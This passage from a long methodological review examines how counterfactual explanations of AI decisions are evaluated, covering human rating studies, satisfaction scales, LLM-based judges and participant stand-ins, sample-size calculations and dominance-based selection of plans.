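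VanNostrand and colleagues also checked whether people knew how well they had understood. Self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in the number of correct answers. Some of this relationship comes from the difference between the two types of explanation, since the groups given ranges scored higher on everything. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between self-rated and actual understanding, even if the two were unrelated within each group. Such ratings can help a developer choose between two very different types of explanation, but they are a poor way to identify individual applicants who have misunderstood.

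Participants who understood what an explanation recommended also didn't always find it acceptable. Sixty-nine of the 252 participants were confused about why the model required particular values, especially when the advice was to borrow more. A few suspected that the lender was predatory. The explanations described the model accurately in these cases, so making them easier to read would not remove the suspicion.

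### Explanations with nothing in them

An extreme way to test a rating is to give people an explanation that contains no useful information. Researchers call such an explanation placebic, a term from experiments in the 1970s by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted uninformative reasons for small inconveniences. If a placebic explanation gets the same rating as a real one, the rating doesn't measure how informative the explanation is.

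Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tried this with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They saw each person's marital status, current age, lifespan and basic pension amount. They practised on ten scenarios, then took a test of ten more without help, earning a bonus for accuracy.

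After each practice scenario, all participants saw the best filing ages. One group received no explanation. Another received placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The third received what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants could apply only the actionable explanation to the next long-lived person. None of the explanations were counterfactuals, so the experiment tests ratings rather than counterfactuals.

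| Group | Average error in practice, years | Average error in test, years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Its advantage over the group with no explanation was significant for bonuses (*p* = 0.036) but not for errors (*p* = 0.073). Yet the actionable and placebic groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction, and a further test indicated that the two averages were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, though this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

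This rating was based on agreement with three statements. Two were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and only one was about satisfaction with its explanations, so it isn't very surprising that people found both agents equally pleasant.

Participants also rated three other statements about whether the explanations had helped, for example by making the scenarios easier to understand. The actionable group gave ratings 0.30 standard deviations higher. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.091), but the researchers couldn't show that the averages were equivalent either. People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to errors (−0.07). Asking about usefulness may therefore be more informative than asking about enjoyment.

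The correlation warrants some caution because participants answered the survey at the end, after seeing their error and bonus for each test scenario. Someone who had earned a good bonus might credit the explanations, whatever they contained. Giving the survey before the test would remove this influence.

The same researchers had found a similar result with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Actionable explanations led to higher puzzle scores than placebic ones, without a significant difference in satisfaction. Placebic explanations did not satisfy people significantly more than no explanation in either experiment, so there is little sign of a placebo effect, in which an empty explanation makes people feel better. The more general problem is that the explanations hardly affected satisfaction.

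### What preference, understanding and success measure

Preference measures which explanation people would rather receive, given what they can see when they choose. It is worth knowing even when it predicts results poorly. Upadhyay and colleagues' participants had to use the reason codes to complete their tasks, but a refused applicant can throw the letter away. If applicants find a list of reasons so unhelpful that they never reapply, the list loses its advantage.

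Different tests of understanding measure different abilities. VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation in front of them, and Warren and colleagues tested whether people could predict an app's decisions after the explanations were removed. Neither ability guarantees a good plan. The counsellors who copied a three-semester counterfactual had understood it correctly, but their plan was still poor. People can also succeed without being able to explain why. In the alien-feeding game, players given the closest counterfactuals grew larger packs but were no better at identifying which plants mattered.

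Success is the measure closest to what an applicant wants, but researchers have to define it. In Upadhyay and colleagues' third experiment, the better explanation depended on whether acceptance or speed mattered more. Their measure also assumes that the applicant should be the one to change. They deliberately excluded challenges to the decision itself from their experiments, but they recommend that researchers and policymakers give such challenges more attention, because many applicants were rejected or accepted late even with the best explanations.

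## Ratings of thirty counterfactuals and language models trained to predict them

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals. They then trained language models to predict the average ratings, so that researchers wouldn't have to collect new ones for every method. On scenarios the models had never seen, the best model correctly classified ratings as low, medium or high 81% of the time. That may be good enough to discard very bad explanations, but the test used only six scenarios, and the model was right only half the time about whether people would expect the advice to work.

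The same group later studied what made people satisfied with explanations in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. People were most satisfied with advice that they found feasible and expected to work. This relationship probably exists partly because people form one overall impression and express it in every answer.

### Thirty scenarios and eight questions

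Domnich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (2025), describes how the researchers built the CounterEval dataset. They generated most scenarios by running DiCE and Domnich's own method, CoDiCE, on public income and diabetes data. They edited some scenarios and wrote others by hand to get extreme cases. One scenario might advise earning €1,000 more and another €10,000 more. Hours of study and average grade could rise together or move in opposite directions. Some advice involved changing age or gender, which people should find unfair.

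In one scenario, participants imagined being a 31-year-old with an increased risk of diabetes, a glucose level of 173, an insulin level of 160 and a body mass index of 32.8. To escape the increased risk, they would need to lower their glucose to 130 and raise their insulin to 181. Participants also read that normal insulin is between 16 and 166, and that a body mass index of 30 or more counts as obese. The advice scores well on sparsity because it changes only two features, but an attentive reader has good reason to doubt it, since it would raise insulin above the normal range and leave weight unchanged.

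Participants answered eight questions about each scenario, always in the same order, starting with satisfaction. The table gives the average over all 30 scenarios and the averages of the lowest- and highest-rated ones. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6, except for complexity, which ranged from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex).

| Quality | What a high rating means | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
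| Satisfaction | it effectively explains how to reach a different outcome | 3.02 | 1.40 | 5.21 |
| Feasibility | the actions are practical and realistic | 3.27 | 1.34 | 5.11 |
| Consistency | its parts don't contradict each other | 3.69 | 1.77 | 5.43 |
| Completeness | it is sufficient to explain the outcome | 3.38 | 1.78 | 5.33 |
| Trust | the changes would bring about the desired outcome | 3.16 | 1.42 | 5.32 |
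| Understandability | the wording is clear | 4.82 | 3.92 | 5.58 |
| Fairness | it is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 3.89 | 1.61 | 5.42 |
| Complexity | it is too complex | −0.26 | −1.03 | 0.84 |

The researchers excluded ten people who failed at least three data quality checks. One warning sign was rating a change in place of birth as feasible. This left 196 people and 5,880 sets of eight answers.

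The wide range of ratings is deliberate and makes them easier to predict. The scenarios' average satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.11 on a six-point scale, compared with 0.17 on a four-point scale for Liedeker and colleagues' mushroom counterfactuals. It is easy to distinguish advice to change your birthplace from advice to study harder. Developers usually need help choosing between two sensible plans, which is much harder.

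### Feasibility, trust and satisfaction

To find out which qualities went with satisfaction, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the individual answers:

$$\text{satisfaction}=\beta_0+\sum_{q}\beta_q\,\text{rating}_q+\varepsilon$$

The weight β for each quality is the predicted rise in satisfaction when that rating goes up by one point and the other ratings stay the same. The error term ε is the part of satisfaction that the ratings don't explain. The researchers then repeated the regression without feasibility and trust.

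| Quality | Weight, all seven qualities | Weight, without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| **Variance in satisfaction explained** | **75.7%** | **58.0%** |

If two people differ by three points on feasibility and give the same ratings on everything else, the regression predicts a difference of about 1.1 points in satisfaction. Fairness has almost no weight in the full regression, but this doesn't show that it is unimportant, because the ratings of the qualities are so correlated that weight can shift from one to another. Every scenario that people found unfair also had low satisfaction, and the weight of fairness rises when feasibility and trust are removed from the regression.

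The weight for complexity is also easy to misread, because the best rating is 0, in the middle of the scale, and a straight line can't represent a best value there. The average scenario was slightly too simple, so a positive weight may only mean that people preferred explanations closer to the right level of detail. The weight therefore may not support the researchers' suggestion that adding detail need not reduce satisfaction.

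### One impression behind several answers

The 75.7% comes from predicting a person's rating from their other answers about the same scenario, so it is not directly comparable with Liedeker and colleagues' weaker results, in which computed metrics mostly predicted ratings worse than guessing the average. Someone who dislikes the diabetes advice may give it low marks on every question, and someone else may rate every scenario generously. Both habits make a person's answers rise and fall together, whatever the questions are about.

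Suppose each answer is a general impression plus some random variation, so that any two of a person's answers have a correlation of ρ. The share of the variance in satisfaction that *k* other answers can explain is then

$$R^2=\frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.75, seven answers explain 72% of the variance and five explain 70%, even though none of the seven qualities has a special connection with satisfaction in this example. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence that the questions capture separate causes of satisfaction, and so is the 58% still explained after feasibility and trust were left out.

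The real drop, from 75.7% to 58.0%, is much larger than in the example, so feasibility and trust do seem more closely connected to satisfaction than the other qualities are. One reason may be the wording, since a person who doubts that the changes would work is unlikely to agree that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". Another may be the order of the questions, because participants rated satisfaction first and may have chosen their later answers to match.

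The survey's length probably encouraged such shortcuts. It contained 240 ratings and took 42 minutes on average, or about ten seconds per rating, including the time to read the scenarios.

Some of the overlap between ratings is real, because advice to change your age, for example, is both infeasible and unfair. To separate this overlap from the effect of a participant's general impression of an explanation, researchers could split the participants in half and use one half's feasibility ratings to predict the other half's satisfaction ratings. CounterEval suits this test because every participant rated every scenario.

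The researchers tested the regression on scenarios it had not been fitted to, and it still explained about 72% of the variance. However, its inputs again included each person's seven other answers about the new scenario, and a developer who had already collected those could ask the eighth question directly.

### Doctors, programmers and everyone else

The researchers also sorted participants into groups with similar rating patterns, such as generous and strict raters. Group membership differed by medical background (*p* = 0.016) and machine learning experience (*p* = 0.030), but not significantly by age or education. The researchers take this to suggest that experts demand more justification and that explanations should suit the audience.

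That may be true, but these data are weak evidence for it. The researchers tested six characteristics, and neither result would pass a standard correction for six tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.008. Only 25 of the original 206 participants had any medical background, and just three worked in medicine. Divided among four kinds of background and four rating groups, those with a medical background average fewer than two per combination, too few for the researchers' chi-squared test to be reliable. A difference in group membership also doesn't show what doctors want from an explanation, and finding that out would require recruiting enough of them.

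### Training a language model to rate

If a language model could predict people's ratings, a developer could test thousands of counterfactuals quickly. Domnich and colleagues averaged the 196 answers for each scenario and quality, producing 240 average ratings. They converted complexity to the same scale as the other qualities, then sorted the averages into low (1–2), medium (3–4) and high (5–6). They then gave a model a scenario and the definition of one quality, and asked it to answer with one of those three labels. Giving it the definitions of all eight qualities, or two worked examples, didn't improve accuracy on average.

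The researchers tested models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They trained on 80% of the ratings and tested on the remaining 48. They chose the test set in two ways, taking either six ratings of each quality or all eight ratings for each of six scenarios.

| Model | Ratings held out, untrained | Ratings held out, fine-tuned | Scenarios held out, untrained | Scenarios held out, fine-tuned |
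|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 45% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | – | 58% | – |

Holding out individual ratings makes the task easier because the same scenario can appear in both the training and the test data. A model might be trained on people's low ratings of the diabetes advice for trust and completeness, then tested on their satisfaction with it. Since ratings of one scenario tend to agree, the model can predict a low rating without using the content of the advice. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the model would rate a new explanation. A useful comparison would be a program that copied the most common rating from the scenario's other questions.

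Holding out whole scenarios removes this shortcut, so 81%, or about 39 correct answers out of 48, is the more meaningful figure. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 90%. The real interval is probably wider, because a model that misjudges one scenario is likely to get several of that scenario's ratings wrong. The researchers also hand-picked the six scenarios from those they had designed to get clearly good or bad ratings on particular qualities, so ordinary output from a counterfactual method may be harder to judge.

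Domnich and colleagues compare their models with random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. This baseline is too weak for some qualities. No scenario averaged below 3.92 for understandability, so "low" is never a sensible answer. For complexity, about nine in ten scenarios were medium if the boundaries between the groups are at 2.5 and 4.5 and the averages are roughly normally distributed. Always answering "medium" would then beat the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, which got 83% for complexity on new scenarios.

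The same model's accuracy for the other qualities ranged from 100% for understandability and fairness to 50% for trust, with 88% for satisfaction and 67% for feasibility. Each figure comes from only six scenarios, so 50% means three right answers. Still, it is worrying that the model did worst on the two qualities most closely related to satisfaction. The researchers suggest that it's often unclear whether a change of category, such as a different type of job, is achievable or would have the intended effect.

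The fine-tuned model never confused low with high in either test, which suggests it could work as a rough filter. But three groups are too coarse for most comparisons between methods. Two methods whose explanations averaged 2.6 and 4.4 for satisfaction would both be classed as medium, although people clearly preferred the second.

### Imitating one participant

An average can't represent both Ana and Ben, so Domnich and colleagues also tried to imitate individual raters. They chose one person from each of the four largest groups of similar raters and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 70B on each person's answers. Accuracy was 90% for two of them, 87% for another and 66% for the fourth.

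These tests used the easier division of the data, in which the same scenarios appeared in training and testing. A model could have seen a participant's low ratings for most questions about a scenario and guessed that the remaining rating was low too. The results suggest that some people answer consistently enough for a model to fill in gaps in their questionnaires. They don't show that a model could predict how a particular applicant would react to a new plan. The participants were also judging imaginary people's situations, so their answers contained little information about what they themselves could change.

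### Seven models take part in a user study

A model can also stand in for a participant in a whole experiment, instead of predicting averages. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues used seven language models to repeat an experiment that the psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had run with people. In the original, participants saw an AI system's decisions about either whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They received counterfactual or causal explanations and rated how helpful each one was. Then they predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases and stated their confidence.

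The statistical analysis tests whether each of the three measures is affected by the type of explanation, by familiarity, and by the interaction between the two, which gives nine results. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of them. Models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Model size did not reliably predict quality, since the small version of Llama 3 matched people better than the large one.

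Six out of nine would be a poor basis for replacing a study whose outcome nobody knew. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues could identify the best models only because they already had the human results. A researcher without those results would have to choose a model without knowing how well it agreed with people, and both the choice of model and the details of the procedure affect the conclusion. Models that could see their earlier answers tended to agree better with people, and averaging several runs improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons.

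With human participants, a statistically significant result suggests that other people would respond similarly. When researchers instead run one model many times, the answers differ only because of randomness in how it generates text and the order of the cases, so a significant result shows that this model responds reliably, not that different people would agree with it. The models' training data may also have included information about the original experiment, which was published in 2023. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that they repeated only one study.

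### Stand-ins in 2026

All the models in these two papers date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and may well be better at judging what most people find feasible or believable, but they would still lack facts that are missing from the text, such as Ben's caring duties.

Results still depend on the model in more recent work. Kenny and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models play loan applicants. The effect of distance had the same direction in all 14, but its strength varied so much between models that a researcher would have little idea of its size.

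Other researchers give the model a task with a correct answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models read a language model's explanation of its own answer, then predicted how it would answer an altered version of the question. Here "counterfactual" means the altered question, and the explanation isn't advice about what to change. Explanations helped both people and models predict better. They also reduced a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

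This use of language models is easier to defend than using them to predict satisfaction, because researchers can check each prediction against what the explained model does. However, the size of the benefit depended on the judge and on how the researchers had altered the questions. An explanation that helps a language model a lot may help a person less, so the language model's score can't be treated as a measure of human understanding.

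The approach works at a scale that user studies can't reach. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents CHIVE, a system that looks for surprising responses by a language model, edits the prompts to find out what caused them, and writes explanations. It produced thousands of explanations from real conversations, and the researchers evaluate them by whether they help predict the model's behaviour on related prompts. A similar test for loan refusals would measure how well an explanation conveys how the lender's model behaves, but not whether the applicant could act on it.

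### Writing explanations for the judge

A developer with an automatic judge could generate many explanations and keep the one with the highest score. Domnich and colleagues propose using their model when generating counterfactuals, but warn that this could lead to "gaming", where explanations score higher with the model without being more relevant to people.

Even harmless errors by the judge become a problem when developers select by its score. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with people's ratings, both are normally distributed, and a program picks the best-scoring of *n* explanations. Measured in standard deviations above the average, the expected human rating of the chosen explanation is

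$$\mathbb{E}[\text{human rating}]=r\,m_n$$

where *m*ₙ is the expected top score among *n* explanations. For 100 explanations, *m*ₙ is about 2.5. With *r* = 0.7, the program picks an explanation that the judge places 2.5 standard deviations above average and people place about 1.8 above. The selection has still helped, but the judge exaggerates the improvement, because the winner tends to be an explanation that it overrated.

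The outcome can be worse if the program can also rewrite the text. It might add "which most applicants manage within a year" to the advice that the refused loan applicant earn $46,000. That phrase could increase the predicted feasibility and trust without making the higher income any easier to reach. A judge that reads only the text cannot check the claim. The original correlation with people's ratings may also not hold for such explanations, since CounterEval contains none written to get high ratings from a judge.

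Maximising predicted trust is particularly risky, because people can believe in a plan that isn't valid. A search could favour a convincing plan that the lender's model would still refuse. The developer can prevent this by running every plan through the lender's model first, which takes very little computation. There is no such check for feasibility, so only new ratings from people can show whether applicants find plans with higher predicted scores easier to follow. Even a judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce people's preference for explanations that sometimes help them less.

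## What an evaluation based on human judgment needs to include

Evaluating a counterfactual explanation takes more than a satisfaction questionnaire. Researchers also have to decide what the explanation is for, recruit people like those who will receive it, ask separately whether the plan it suggests is feasible and whether that plan would work, and check what people achieve with the explanation. To test a metric against ratings, they need many more explanations than the 30 Liedeker and colleagues had, because an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85.

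Computed metrics can still replace ratings for some purposes, but they should first predict ratings or outcomes for new explanations and in new domains.

### A test for each purpose

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old applicant could use the age counterfactual to challenge the bank but not to get the loan. A single quality rating would mix up these two uses. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) points out that what counts as an explanation depends on the user's goals, and lists ten questions that might lead someone to want one, from "How does it work?" to "What do I do if it gets it wrong?"

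Researchers should name an explanation's purpose before choosing a measure. If it is meant to help people understand the model, researchers can ask participants to predict its decisions on new applications after removing the explanations. If it is meant to help people reverse a decision, they can ask participants to change an application and resubmit it. If it is meant to help people contest a decision, they can put a wrong income in some of the files and count how many participants notice it with each kind of explanation.

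### Asking the people affected about their own lives

Raters' experience with explanation methods can affect which explanations they prefer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of why a network had recognised an animal in a photo. Overall, they preferred a method called ProtoPNet. People who had used explanation methods before strongly preferred it, while those who hadn't preferred another method, ACE.

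Many researchers don't check for such differences. Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*. Of the 152 studies that targeted only lay users, they found no sign in 107 that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. Liedeker and colleagues did ask, and their participants rated their own machine learning experience at an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (extensive), which seems high for people meant to represent the general public.

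A loan study should recruit people who have recently sought credit, including some whom a lender refused. Participants also need to understand the features in the plan. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes knowing what a feature means and how it is measured from understanding why it is relevant to the prediction. The two kinds of understanding correlated at 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categorical ones, so people can have one without the other. Tominaga and colleagues' participants, for example, presumably knew what a LinkedIn account was but not why a lender would care about it.

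Researchers should ask participants, before showing them any plan, which features they can't change, how far they could change the others, and by when. The answers bring facts such as Ben's evenings with his father into the evaluation. Every group in the experiment should answer these questions, because being asked may make people more satisfied. In a laboratory task, researchers can instead give participants facts that the model lacks, as Upadhyay and colleagues did with their timetable. These should include some facts that fit the plan and some that conflict with it.

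### Feasible, effective, attractive or successful

For plan A, earning $46,000 instead of $40,000, a researcher could use these four measures:

| Measure | Question or record |
|---|---|
| Perceived feasibility | Could you earn $46,000 within six months? |
| Belief that the change would work | If you did, how likely would the lender be to approve the loan? |
| Willingness to act | Would you do this to get the loan? |
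| Objective outcome | Did the lender approve a new application within six months? |

Any of these can differ from the others. Ana might think she could work the overtime but doubt that it would persuade the lender, and so not do it. A developer who knew only that she was dissatisfied might look for an easier plan, even though she needed better evidence that this one would work.

Writing separate questions doesn't guarantee separate answers. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns a system for identifying fake reviews, used questions on six qualities, including satisfaction, trust and understandability. The researchers checked whether people distinguished between the qualities with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. For qualities *A* and *B*, it is

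$$\text{HTMT}=\frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{BB}}}$$

The numerator is the average correlation between a question about *A* and a question about *B*. The denominator combines the average correlation among the *A* questions with the average among the *B* questions. If satisfaction questions correlate with each other at 0.7, trust questions do too, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.63, the ratio is 0.63/0.7, or 0.9. At that ratio, people answer a question about trust almost as if it were another question about satisfaction. Many of the ratios exceeded the usual limit of 0.85 to 0.90.

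The researchers kept the six qualities separate anyway, partly because people's answers to the questions about each quality were consistent. This consistency shows that each set of questions measures something, but it doesn't show that the sets measure different things. Having one group of people rate feasibility and another rate willingness avoids the problem.

### How Hoffman's satisfaction scale was tested

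Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a common starting point. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, each with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They cover whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough, complete and useful for people's goals, and whether they help people understand how the model works, how to use it, how accurate it is and when to trust it.

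To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many people found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the researchers dropped it. It was also the only statement for which agreement meant a worse explanation, so someone who agrees with everything now gets the top score, however good or bad the explanation is.

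The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to different questions are, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. But consistent answers can all reflect the same irrelevant thing, such as how friendly the wording is. To test whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate explanations of things like cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference wasn't significant at the usual level (*p* < 0.08). The volunteers apparently used a different version of the scale from the one now common, which has eight five-point questions and a maximum score of 40.

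Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this evidence only weakly supports that conclusion, and none of it concerns counterfactuals. Another popular questionnaire, the ten-question System Causability Scale, has a similar weakness because it is based on one small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024).

### Building a better questionnaire

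Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, took more steps to build a scale of how well people feel they can predict a system. They interviewed 40 people and wrote 60 statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Six experts then judged how relevant and clear each statement was. Next, 25 people rephrased the statements in their own words and explained their answers. Some of them said they were neutral but chose 5 on a seven-point scale, so the researchers put a verbal label on every point. These steps left 12 statements.

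Then 200 people each saw one of five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some versions were more consistent than others or came with more examples. The researchers kept the six best statements. Scores on these differed clearly between versions, and the version a person saw accounted for about 25% of the variation. A recourse questionnaire could be tested the same way, by showing participants plans that are plainly easy, hard or impossible for them. If the feasibility scores don't differ between these plans, the questions need rewriting.

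A second experiment with 200 people shows why even a well-built scale can't replace an objective test. Participants saw 20 examples of a program judging whether restaurant reviews were positive, then predicted its judgments of new sentences. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions less accurate but didn't significantly change how predictable they found it. They also found the program more predictable when its judgments were explained with coloured text than with bar charts of the same information, but the kind of explanation didn't significantly affect how accurately they predicted its judgments.

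On its own, Schuff and colleagues' scale of perceived predictability correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.05, *p* = 0.478), so a developer who used it alone to pick out the people who understood the program would do little better than chance. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that perceived predictability predicts accuracy in a model that also includes trust and another questionnaire, which overlaps heavily with their scale (a correlation of 0.86).

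Uninformative explanations are another useful control. They should have the same length and layout as the real ones, so that any difference in ratings comes from the content. A recourse study could also include plans that would not get the applicant approved by the lender's model. If participants are as confident in these plans as in valid ones, their confidence is not evidence that a plan works.

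Such a comparison needs enough people. In the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, 29 people received no explanation, 32 received empty ones and 35 received useful ones, and satisfaction with the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.851). According to Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992), an experiment with three groups needs 52 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so useful explanations may still have been moderately more satisfying. To conclude that two averages are practically the same, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would ignore and test whether the real one is smaller, as Shymanski and colleagues did in their later experiment.

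### How many raters each explanation needs

Agreement between raters determines how many people must judge each explanation. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between explanations:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explanations}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{explanations}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The second term in the denominator is the variation between generous and strict raters. The third contains both real disagreement and carelessness. Researchers can begin to separate the two by collecting repeat ratings.

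To get average ratings with a reliability of ρ*ₖ*, researchers need

$$k=\frac{\rho_k\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho_k)}$$

raters per explanation. For a reliability of 0.8, that is 16 raters if ρ is 0.2, 36 if it is 0.1 and 76 if it is 0.05. Liedeker and colleagues had about 24. A pilot study can estimate ρ before researchers pay for the main one.

Average ratings also hide disagreement like Ana's and Ben's. When people can choose among several plans, a plan that half of them love and half can't follow is more useful than one that everyone finds tolerable, even if both have the same average rating. Researchers should publish the spread of ratings for each plan and the share of people who have at least one plan they can follow.

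### How many explanations and participants a study needs

Most of these sample sizes, which give an 80% chance of detecting an effect, come from Cohen. The one for measuring the same people twice comes from a university table, *Necessary Sample Size for one & two samples*.

| Effect to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 between a metric and average ratings | 28 explanations |
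| Correlation of 0.3 | 85 explanations |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 783 explanations |
| Difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups | 64 people per group |
| The same difference, with everyone trying both explanations | 34 people |
| Success rates of 40% and 50% | 392 people per group |

In the first three rows, the sample size is the number of explanations, because each explanation supplies one pair of numbers, its metric score and its average rating. More raters make the averages more reliable, but they don't increase the sample from 30 explanations to 85.

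Even 85 explanations may be too few. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.27, which takes 107 explanations to detect. With a reliability of 0.6, it takes 144. Testing several metrics also requires more explanations, because some could pass the test by chance. Cohen recommends a stricter threshold of 1% for each test in that case, which raises the number needed from 85 to 125.

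A study needs many fewer participants if everyone tries both explanations. (The 34 in the table assumes that a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5.) But someone who learns the lender's rules from the first explanation may do better with the second, whatever it contains. Researchers can vary the order of the explanations and use different applicants for each, or give each person only one kind of explanation.

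The explanations should also come from several domains and several methods, since one method may produce only a narrow range of them. Liedeker and colleagues' correlations between metrics and ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.31 across their three datasets, so a metric with an average correlation of 0.3 could easily be useless in another domain. Keane and colleagues recommend experiments across domains to find which distance measure best matches people's judgments, how many changes are too many, and whether people notice counterfactuals unlike anything in the data.

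### When a metric can replace ratings

A metric could be used as a proxy if it predicts ratings or outcomes for a new set of explanations better than guessing the average and better than counting the changes. Researchers should fix the metric's formula, including any weights, before seeing those ratings or outcomes. The new set should include some explanations from methods that played no part in developing the metric.

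One way to express the result is as the number of raters the metric could replace. If it has a correlation of *r* with the average that a very large number of people would give, it is as informative as

$$k=\frac{r^2(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-r^2)}$$

raters. With *r* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, that is three. A developer who would otherwise have shown each plan to two colleagues could reasonably use the metric instead, but it would be a poor substitute for 36 applicants. A metric that predicts ratings also doesn't necessarily predict success on a second application, so each use needs its own test.

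Next, researchers should repeat the test in a domain they didn't use to develop the metric, without adjusting the weights. Success with loans and mortgages is weak evidence that the metric will work for medical advice. A metric that works only for lending can still serve as a proxy for human judgment in that domain.

The last test is needed once developers start to optimise for the metric. For each applicant, researchers can produce one plan with an ordinary search and another with a search that maximises the metric, then ask people which they would rather follow. By Cohen's figures, 85 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting a 65% preference for one kind of plan. If the scores rise but people have no preference or choose the ordinary plans, developers should stop optimising for the metric, even if it still predicts ratings of ordinary plans. They should repeat the test whenever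 a new method optimises for the metric. Language models that predict ratings should have to pass the same tests.

### Letting applicants choose from a shortlist

Users can settle some trade-offs without a metric. Stefanowski notes that beyond validity there are no clear guidelines on which criteria to use for counterfactuals, and proposes collecting plans from several methods and dropping every plan that another dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Users can then look at all the remaining plans and choose if there are few, while a program picks one if there are many.

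Suppose the refused loan applicant could also get approval by repaying over a longer period (plan C), and the three plans have the following scores. Lower is better on both measures.

| | Proximity | Distance to data |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: earn more | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Plan B: borrow less | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Plan C: repay over longer | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Plan B beats plan C on both criteria, so the applicant doesn't see plan C. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so the applicant sees both, and nobody has to decide how to weigh proximity against closeness to the data.

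*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) gives an example in which nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old self-employed man in census data. Five didn't change the model's decision, and 18 changed his race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, only 13 were undominated on three criteria: proximity, distance to the data, and the share of nearby examples that the model puts in the desired class. The program then combined the best score on each criterion into a hypothetical ideal and picked the actual counterfactual closest to it.

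The winning plan was to have $17,327 in capital gains instead of none. It requires only one change and has good scores, but few people without investments could carry it out. This is a strong reason to let people choose whenever the list of plans is short enough. They should compare the plans rather than their scores, since Stępka and colleagues accept that the scores mean little to non-experts.

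A dominated plan is worse only on the chosen criteria, although Stępka and colleagues call such plans "objectively worse". For an applicant who needs the full $20,000 and can't earn more, plan C is the only useful one, but the dominance filter has already removed it. Applicants should therefore rule out what they can't do before the program compares the remaining plans. This applicant would rule out A and B, which leaves plan C.

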